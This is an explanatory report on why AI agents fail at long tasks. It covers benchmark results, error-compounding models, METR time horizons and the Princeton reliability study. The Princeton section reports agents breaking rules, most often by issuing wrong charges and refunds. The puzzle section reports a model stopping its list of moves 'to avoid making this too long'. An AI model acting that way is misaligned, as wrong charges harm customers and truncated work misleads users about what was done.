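Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on work from their own research group, Epoch AI. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the team applied the same standards it would expect of human staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. This average doesn't show how many tasks they finished, because a model could meet about two-thirds of the criteria on every task without finishing any.

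### Freelance projects

Models had their lowest success rates on freelance work. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed the Remote Labor Index. It tests AI on paid projects from platforms such as Upwork, across 23 sectors including video editing, architecture, jewellery design and game development. Evaluators compare the AI's work with a human professional's and judge whether a client would pay for it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

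In June, Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) called the index a new benchmark from Scale AI, but it had launched in late 2025. The best agent at launch automated 2.5% of projects, and by mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.6 held the record at 4.17%. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who contributed to the research at Scale AI, told the magazine she didn't expect a rapid jump.

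The record then almost quadrupled. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These models also had better harnesses than earlier ones, so the models themselves may not account for all of the improvement. Fable 5.2, the newer version tested in ShellBench, may do better than Fable 5.

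Sehwag said that agents could complete parts of the projects but couldn't reliably finish whole ones. An AI might produce an attractive window design, for example, but a client won't pay for it if the dimensions are wrong. In some image tasks, such as logos, evaluators sometimes preferred the AI's work to the human's. A logo has to look good but may not need exact measurements.

### Bookings and purchases on live websites

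ClawBench, which is separate from ShellBench, tests agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as buying things, making appointments and applying for jobs, across 144 live websites. One task is to book a one-way economy flight from New York to Los Angeles on 31 December. To prevent a real purchase, a browser extension blocks the final request before it reaches the airline.

Neurohive's *ClawBench* reports that the best agent completed 33% of the tasks. The results come from early 2026, so newer models may do better. On the Steel.dev leaderboard, GPT-5.4, a large reasoning model, scored 6.5%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.3%. General ability alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The set-up may have suited some models better, or some may have been more willing to submit forms.

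### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | Typical job | Best completion rate | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench | An errand in a folder of emails and documents | 62.5% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Agents' Last Exam | A professional assignment of hours to weeks | 38.2% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| ClawBench | A booking, purchase or form on a live website | 33% | A model from early 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A paid freelance project | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |

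The tests used different models, which explains part of the spread in scores. Scores on ClawBench and the Remote Labor Index would probably be higher with models from November 2026. But GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5% on ShellBench and 34.2% on Agents' Last Exam, so most of the gap between those two tests must come from something other than the choice of model.

The order of the models changes too. Opus 5.5 scored four points higher than Astra on the professional assignments, but more than 15 points lower on the errands. Differences in harnesses and effort levels may explain some of this reversal. Even so, a ranking from one kind of work isn't a reliable guide to choosing a model for another.

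Task length is a likely reason for the lower scores on professional work. In ShellBench, the median attempt took 1.3 to 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness. Opus 5.5 ran for almost 183 hours on Agents' Last Exam, or about an hour and a quarter per task if it attempted all 147 public tasks. GPT-5.5's drop from 26.2% on all the assignments to 8.6% on the hardest, with the model and grading unchanged, also suggests that length matters. The hardest assignments may be difficult in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole drop.

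Strict grading lowers the scores on both tests. A typical ShellBench task has seven or eight criteria. An agent that met each one 94% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them only about 63% of the time, which is close to Astra's actual result. Real failures aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a low pass rate can come from work that is mostly right.

Pass rates and average scores are easy to confuse. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* lists a best average of 75.8 on a revised version of the Berkeley test with 122 tasks, while the highest pass rate on Snorkel AI's earlier leaderboard was 38.2%. The higher figure probably reflects some progress, but because it is an average score, it doesn't mean that agents now finish three-quarters of the tasks.

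Some jobs also depend on information the agent doesn't have. ShellBench puts the necessary facts in the workspace, so an agent that searches thoroughly can find them. In an office, a colleague may know which client dislikes phone calls or why last year's figures look odd, but never have written it down. Hong and colleagues' tasks require models to gather context, as human staff have to. An agent that doesn't detect that information is missing can produce a tidy report based on a wrong assumption.

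File types also matter. ShellBench agents use text commands and tools, mostly to work with emails, spreadsheets and other documents. Many freelance projects end in a video, a building plan or a game, so the agent has to create something visual and inspect the result. You can spot a wrong date in an email by reading it, but a mistake in a video may appear for only a second. None of these tests varies only the file type, so they can't show how much of the difference it explains.

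### How people would score

Only ClawBench has something like a human success rate. Human annotators completed all 153 tasks, and the researchers recorded their actions as the reference for the agents. The tasks are therefore possible, but an ordinary person might not complete all of them at the first attempt, since the annotators' job was to produce a correct example.

The Remote Labor Index compares every AI submission with a professional's work, so a human-level score may be well below 100%. If a second, equally good freelancer did the same projects, evaluators would sometimes prefer one freelancer's work and sometimes the other's, so the second might match or beat the first on only somewhat more than half of the projects. The AI's 15.8% would still be far below that.

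Professionals supplied the assignments in Agents' Last Exam, so people evidently do this kind of work. But the leaderboard ranks only AI systems, and a lawyer or engineer might also fail some assignments if a single mistake meant no credit.

ShellBench has no human score, so Astra's 62.5% is hard to interpret. A busy person could easily choose the right restaurant and forget to list one of the five files. If careful people passed 70% of the tasks, Astra would be close to human reliability on them. If they passed 98%, its failure rate would be almost 19 times theirs.

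## Why do small error rates ruin long tasks?

Suppose an agent enters 100 receipts into a spreadsheet and gets each one right 99% of the time. The sheet will contain one mistake on average. If a single mistake is enough to fail the job, the agent will fail almost two times in three.

If $p$ is the chance of getting one step right, the chance of getting two right is $p \times p$, and for $n$ steps

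$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps correct}) = p^n.$$

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that steps fail independently, and that no mistake gets repaired. The chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is then $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, for one agent and $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, for the other. The two agents would score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single receipts, but someone with 100 receipts would find one of them far more useful. This arithmetic may explain part of the gap between short errands and long professional assignments in the tests above.

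### LeCun's argument that language models are doomed

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the text so far, including what the model has already written. Researchers call such models autoregressive, and some have used the formula to argue that the design has a built-in limit.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture he gave at Harvard while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He drew all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. LeCun wrote on his slide that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If $e$ is 1 in 10,000, an answer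 of 10,000 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and if $e$ is 1 in 1,000, less than once in 20,000 attempts.

LeCun accepted that training can reduce $e$, but he wrote in a 2023 thread, reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that one "simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He was still presenting the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

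Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is fine. The argument assumes that errors are independent and impossible to undo, which needs testing in real systems. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

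### Uneven, harmless and repaired errors

Some tokens are much harder to get right than others. In an expense report, the amounts and dates matter a great deal, while most of the surrounding words are easy. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore gives separate error rates to $k$ key tokens and to the other $n-k$:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

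Suppose a report has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are key tokens with an error rate of 1% and the rest have an error rate of one in 100,000. The report has an 81% chance of being correct. Spreading the same average error rate evenly over all 1,000 tokens would also give 81%, so the unevenness matters only when the report gets longer. Adding 1,000 tokens of easy explanation would lower the chance only to 80%, but adding 1,000 tokens that include 20 more amounts and dates would lower it to 66%. Long answers are therefore less likely to contain an error than LeCun's formula suggests if the extra length is mostly easy text. This doesn't help the agent with the receipts, because twice as many receipts means twice as many amounts.

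Many slips also do no harm. An agent may open the wrong folder, see that the receipts aren't there and go back. LeCun's $e$ covers only tokens that rule out a correct answer, so it shouldn't include that detour or a wrong digit that the model corrects three lines later. But then nobody can tell from a token alone whether it counts toward $e$, because that depends on what the model does next.

Models repair some of their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) examined dozens of failed agent runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to a mistake, while older ones tended to repeat the failed action. If an agent makes errors at rate $e$ per step and repairs a share $c$ of them, its chance of finishing $n$ steps with no unrepaired errors is $(1-e(1-c))^n$. The next table uses an error rate of 1%.

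| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

Correcting nine in ten errors raises the agent's chance of processing 100 receipts without a remaining error from 37% to 90%, the same gain as if it had made a tenth as many errors to begin with. On 1,000 receipts, the chance is back at 37%. Correcting a fixed share of errors lets an agent handle longer tasks, but its chance of success still falls as the tasks get longer.

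Strong checking can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. If no errors were corrected, a model with an even chance of writing the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof without a fatal error could make only about one such error per 25 million lines. Claude didn't need to be that accurate because Lean checked every step.

No tool can check a spreadsheet the way Lean checks a proof, and an agent that checks its own work may miss the same errors it was prone to make. The 1% of errors that remain may also be the hardest to see.

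### Ord's half-life

Steps are hard to count in real work, since writing an email could be one step or fifty. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead measured a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. He borrowed his model from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next moment if it hasn't failed yet, is constant, so each extra minute of human working time adds the same risk.

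Success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance. If $h$ is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. A two-hour task is two one-hour tasks in a row, so its chance is half of a half, or 25%. To find the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, set $2^{-t/h} = 0.8$, which gives

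$$t = h\,\log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.322\,h,$$

or about 19 minutes. For 99%, the multiplier is $\log_2(1/0.99) \approx 0.0145$ and the horizon is about 52 seconds. An agent that can do an hour's work half the time would be dependable only for jobs that take a person less than a minute.

Ord tested his half-life curve on METR's data, which covered 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR had fitted a log-logistic curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. Ord judged that his curve fitted about as well overall, better for some models and worse for others, but he didn't run a formal comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Given the same 50% horizon, the half-life curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes.

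In METR's paper, the tested models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A constant half-life would make them about three times shorter, so agents fail more often on short tasks than Ord's model suggests. People didn't fit the model either. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. They may have been better at recovering from mistakes, although Ord noted that mixing people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

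In February 2026 he changed his mind. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

With $k = 1$ this is the half-life model, and with $k$ below 1 the hazard falls over time. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reported that $k$ was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The predictions for an agent with a one-hour horizon show that the change matters most at the extremes.

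| Prediction | Constant hazard ($k = 1$) | Falling hazard ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a two-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 9% |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord found that the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. He called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". The 52-second figure therefore shows how much a one-hour horizon can shrink, but it is not a reliable estimate for a real agent.

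### Do agents get safer as they go?

A falling hazard would be good news, because it would mean that an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. But the same curve can appear when the hazard within each task is constant, if some tasks are harder than others. If half of all one-hour tasks are easy and an agent completes 90% of them, while the other half are hard and it completes 10%, its average success rate is 50%. If every task then becomes twice as long, with the same constant hazard, the agent's success rate falls to 81% on the easy tasks and 1% on the hard ones. The average is 41%, far above the 25% that a single half-life predicts, because easy tasks make up more of the remaining successes.

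Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no log-logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length, however precise, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task give more information, because they show how much the tasks differ from each other. When Zhao used repeated runs to reanalyse METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising one.

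Even that result depends on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task on its own. Zhao tested a similar assumption on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplied the last result by one number from a list and added another. The model worked through 100 chains of 24 steps eight times each. It also worked through the same 24 steps, with the same numbers, eight times each as the first half of a 48-step chain. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long ones.

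Most of the drop came from the longer lists in the request, which added only 144 tokens. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 31.5 percentage points on its first 48 steps when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that. Neither is a frontier model and the chains are very different from office work, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the results do show that splitting a long job can lower the error rate as well as limit the damage from an error. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short chain. In real work, someone or something would have to make sure that the halfway result was correct.

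### Following a plan for thousands of steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same formula. Setting $p^H = s$ and solving for $H$ gives the number of steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
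| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

From row to row, the gain in accuracy shrinks from 9 points to 0.9 and then to 0.09, while the number of steps grows about tenfold each time. On a benchmark of short questions, progress would seem to be stalling just as the models became able to handle much longer tasks.

The team also wanted to know whether models fail on long tasks because they can't make a plan or because they can't carry one out, so they supplied the plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned every word a number. In each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. If the total is 50 and the next words are "table" (12) and "cloud" (−30), the new total is 32. The model didn't need any other knowledge and didn't have to decide what to do next.

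Nearly all of the smaller open models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, the chance of a perfect run fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The chance fell sooner because accuracy per turn declined as the task went on.

Long inputs were one cause, and the models' own mistakes were another. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and think it happens because a model trained to continue text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. The formula $p^n$ assumes that errors are independent, so it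 underestimates how hard long tasks are when earlier errors make later ones more likely.

Larger models handled a long record better, but they still made more errors when the record contained errors. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because some made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Thinking, where a model trained with reinforcement learning writes out its reasoning before it answers, removed the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when every answer in the record was wrong as when every answer was right.

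The researchers then gave frontier models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, Gemini's accuracy would be about 99.81% per step and GPT-5's about 99.99%, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would let GPT-5 complete about 18 times as many steps.

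Adding numbers is an unusually tidy task, and a model can do it in any order. The researchers therefore also tested models on multiplying chains of small matrices, where order matters, and found a similar benefit from thinking. Agents' work is messier than either task, so the researchers also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, as when an agent kept rewording the same useless search, but they acknowledge that it is hard to tell which steps in such runs were wrong. They also describe their results as observations about current models, which further training could change.

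### The puzzle experiments

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple had reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks it takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

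The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models might face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

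Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Lawsen credits mostly to Claude Opus, raised several objections, including that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents have to cross a river, and no actor can be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple had counted those puzzles as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.

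Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting their answers short. In one replication, a model stopped listing moves and wrote that it was doing so "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Most attempts succeeded, though there were too few for a firm estimate of the success rate.

Apple's researchers removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and their main result still held. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, far below the models' limits. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255, so they weren't just stopping early. On River Crossing, they already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

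The sharp drop in accuracy as disks are added to the Tower of Hanoi is weaker evidence of a change in the model's reasoning than it looks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the solve rate would fall sharply even if accuracy per move stayed constant. At 99.5% per move, a model would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and under 1% with ten.

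Still, compounding at a constant rate can't explain all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means it solved 98% of those puzzles, the same accuracy per move would have let it solve about 85% with eight disks, but it solved almost none. It got past move 100 before its first mistake with ten disks, but didn't reach move 50 with 12. Its accuracy per move must have fallen as the puzzles grew, much as Zhao's model did worse on the same steps inside a longer chain. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of words, so that randomness wasn't the main cause.

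*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one, may become imprecise when the text contains many similar tokens, as a long list of disk moves does. The models would then make mistakes more because they lose track of their place in the task than because they forget the method. The study derived a formula for the error rate from this idea, and in several cases it matched the errors of DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models.

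Sinha and colleagues also dispute Apple's reading. The models followed the correct method for dozens of moves, so they evidently knew it but failed to carry it through. This suggests a remedy for practical tasks, which is to let the model use tools. Apple's researchers banned tools because they would hide whether the models could reason, which was sensible for their question. But an agent doing real work can write and run the short program that Lawsen asked for. It can also write a program to add up receipts, but not one to decide whether each dinner was a business expense.

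### Newer models on long tasks

The collapse persists in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then dropped sharply, often by more than half, at a size that depended on the puzzle. Utsho and colleagues take an abrupt drop as a sign that models rely on brittle shortcuts, since real reasoning should get worse gradually. That doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi, because their own formula, $p^{2^n-1}$, gives an abrupt drop as the number of disks $n$ grows, even if the chance $p$ of getting each move right stays constant.

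*LEAD* (2026) put the best strategy for two of Apple's puzzles in the prompt and had the models write out the position after every move. This made it possible to distinguish badly chosen moves from good moves recorded wrongly. The study describes the models' main weakness as a failure to recover from errors. $p^n$ is so severe because it also assumes no recovery.

The strongest recent models still do worse as the number of steps grows. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which a chain of mechanical events must play out. On one set of tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness fell by about four-fifths between short chains and chains of 13 steps. Without that harness, Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps. GPT-6 Astra held up best in OpenAI's Codex harness, so how quickly errors build up depends on the harness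 as well as the model. Longer chains also make the scenes more complicated, which may explain some of the drop.

### How low the error rate would have to go

LeCun may be right that training can never bring $e$ to zero, but no real job is infinitely long. For a job of $n$ steps and a target success rate $s$, an agent needs an unrepaired error rate of about

$$e \approx \frac{-\ln s}{n}.$$

To have a 50% chance of completing 100 receipts without a mistake, the agent must average no more than one error in about 144 entries. For a 99% chance, the limit is one in about 10,000, and for 99.9%, one in about 100,000. An agent can therefore seem excellent on each part of a job and still be a poor choice for the whole of it. But the formula sets no lower limit on $e$. GPT-5 made roughly one error in 10,000 steps on the adding task, about one-eighteenth the rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released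 only a few months earlier.

Unreliability would be a ceiling only if something else stopped the unrepaired error rate from falling, and steps that the agent fails every time could do that. If the agent never notices that two of the receipts are for the same dinner, its chance of success on that step is zero, and so is its chance of completing the whole task correctly, however accurate it is on the other 99 steps.

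## Is reliability improving, and does it keep pace with capability?

Models' error rates have fallen quickly on some long tasks, such as adding up long lists of numbers. Two research groups have studied whether agents are becoming more reliable in general. Their results seem to disagree, in large part because they measured different things. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University found that two years of new models brought only small gains in reliability, while METR found that the length of task a model can complete doubles every few months.

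### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed the earlier audit, and on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

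Each model tried every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but results can still vary, partly because a busy server may do the calculations in a different order. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed details such as date formats, and made tools fail a fifth of the time. After each agent finished, they asked it how confident it was.

To measure how often repeated runs gave the same result, they took each task's success rate $p$ and calculated

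$$C = (2p-1)^2,$$

then averaged $C$ over all tasks. One of their examples is an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times. With $p = 0.6$, its consistency is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

| Successes in five runs | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails therefore scores as well as one that always succeeds. The researchers designed the measure this way to separate consistency from capability. The two invented agents with the receipts job both succeeded in 53% of their runs. The agent that passed its three tasks five, three and zero times has a consistency of 0.68, while the one that passed them three, three and two times has a consistency of 0.04.

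Estimating consistency from five runs makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, its true consistency would be zero, but its estimated consistency from five runs would average 0.2.

For predictability, the researchers looked at two properties of an agent's stated confidence. Calibration is good if the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination is good if it gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and claims 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which results to check.

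| Property | Result in recent models |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Still low in all models, with little improvement |
| Coping with tool faults and changed formats | Close to the maximum in most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Clearly better, especially in Claude models |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench, but flat or worse on GAIA |
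| Safety | Far fewer broken rules, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation |

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models from all three companies showed much the same pattern, which the researchers call an industry-wide plateau. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

### How much the overall score can show

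The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers report safety separately because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Consistency is itself an average of how consistent the agent's outcomes, sequence of actions and resource use are. Getting the same outcome every time therefore counts for only one-ninth of the overall score, so doubling a model's outcome consistency from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise its overall score by only about 0.04.

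Another two-ninths of the score measure how well agents handle tool faults and changed formats, where most models had little room to improve. A further two-ninths depend on whether the agent takes the same steps and uses the same resources each time. A customer who mainly wants the right refund may not care about the steps, though an auditor might. A nearly flat overall score is therefore weak evidence that agents have stopped becoming more dependable. The low score for outcome consistency is more worrying, because that metric directly measures whether an agent will repeat a success.

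Rabanser and colleagues list several limits to their study. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each ran in a single harness, so results might differ in another. A language model judged the safety violations. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and running at zero temperature may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

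They also consider the objection that reliability doesn't need separate study because a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from perfect accuracy and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Until then, accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether a model fails on the same tasks each time, so that a person can take over those tasks, or fails at random.

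This reply gives a good reason to measure reliability separately, but it doesn't show that more capable models will remain unreliable at a particular job. An agent that reconciles receipts doesn't have to pass ever harder tests. If new models keep getting better at reconciling receipts, users will eventually have a dependable agent for that job, even if the same models are erratic on whatever researchers test next.

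### How METR measures a time horizon

An early version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and bases each task's length on how long their successful attempts take. An agent then tries every task six times.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, the curve is

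$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which are 0 at a 50% chance, about 1.39 at 80% and about 4.60 at 99%. $\alpha$ is higher for a more capable model, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 2.45 doublings longer than the second, so $\beta$ is about $1.39/2.45 = 0.57$. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of 29 seconds. If the 80% horizon were 30 minutes, the 99% horizon would be 54 seconds, nearly twice as long.

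METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be so short that they would be hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also change the result substantially. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow similarly, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. That may be right, but the published data can't confirm it for the success rates that unsupervised work often needs.

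A time horizon is also a poor guide to how reliably a model handles large batches of small jobs. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because the work splits easily into independent pieces. By the same rule, processing 100 receipts would be one short task done 100 times. A model could have a horizon of many hours and still be unlikely to process all 100 without a mistake.

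### A forecast overtaken in five weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast how long the best AI model's 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model then on METR's chart, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year, and at that pace it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra predicted 24 hours because recent progress had been faster, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

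On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon of about 12 hours. In five weeks, the measured horizon had grown by more than a third of the increase she had expected for the whole year. By March she was guessing that it would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

She didn't put much trust in the exact figure, whose 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set had only 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and the time a human would need for many of the longest tasks was guessed rather than measured. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

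Cotra also suggested that very long projects might be collections of shorter ones. Agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might then work on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing the pieces. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole. It would also depend heavily on reliability, because the risk of failure on each piece would compound across the project.

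### How certain the trend is

METR's latest estimate is that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. At the two ends of the interval, it would grow about fivefold or fiftyfold, so the horizon is clearly growing at an uncertain rate.

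METR's November 2026 update to its time horizon plot found that models did worse on costlier tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker where the work needed judgement. The update extrapolates to tasks of 200 hours, or about five working weeks.

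Extrapolating that far is risky. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined METR's earlier data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They instead estimated the curve's shape from the data, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their more flexible curves also better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting.

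The flat stretch mainly affects the estimates for older models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into human time, the rescaled curve almost exactly matched METR's. But they warn that another flat or unusually steep stretch could lie beyond the roughly 30 hours the data covered. Doubling a horizon of 100 hours might then take very little improvement or a great deal.

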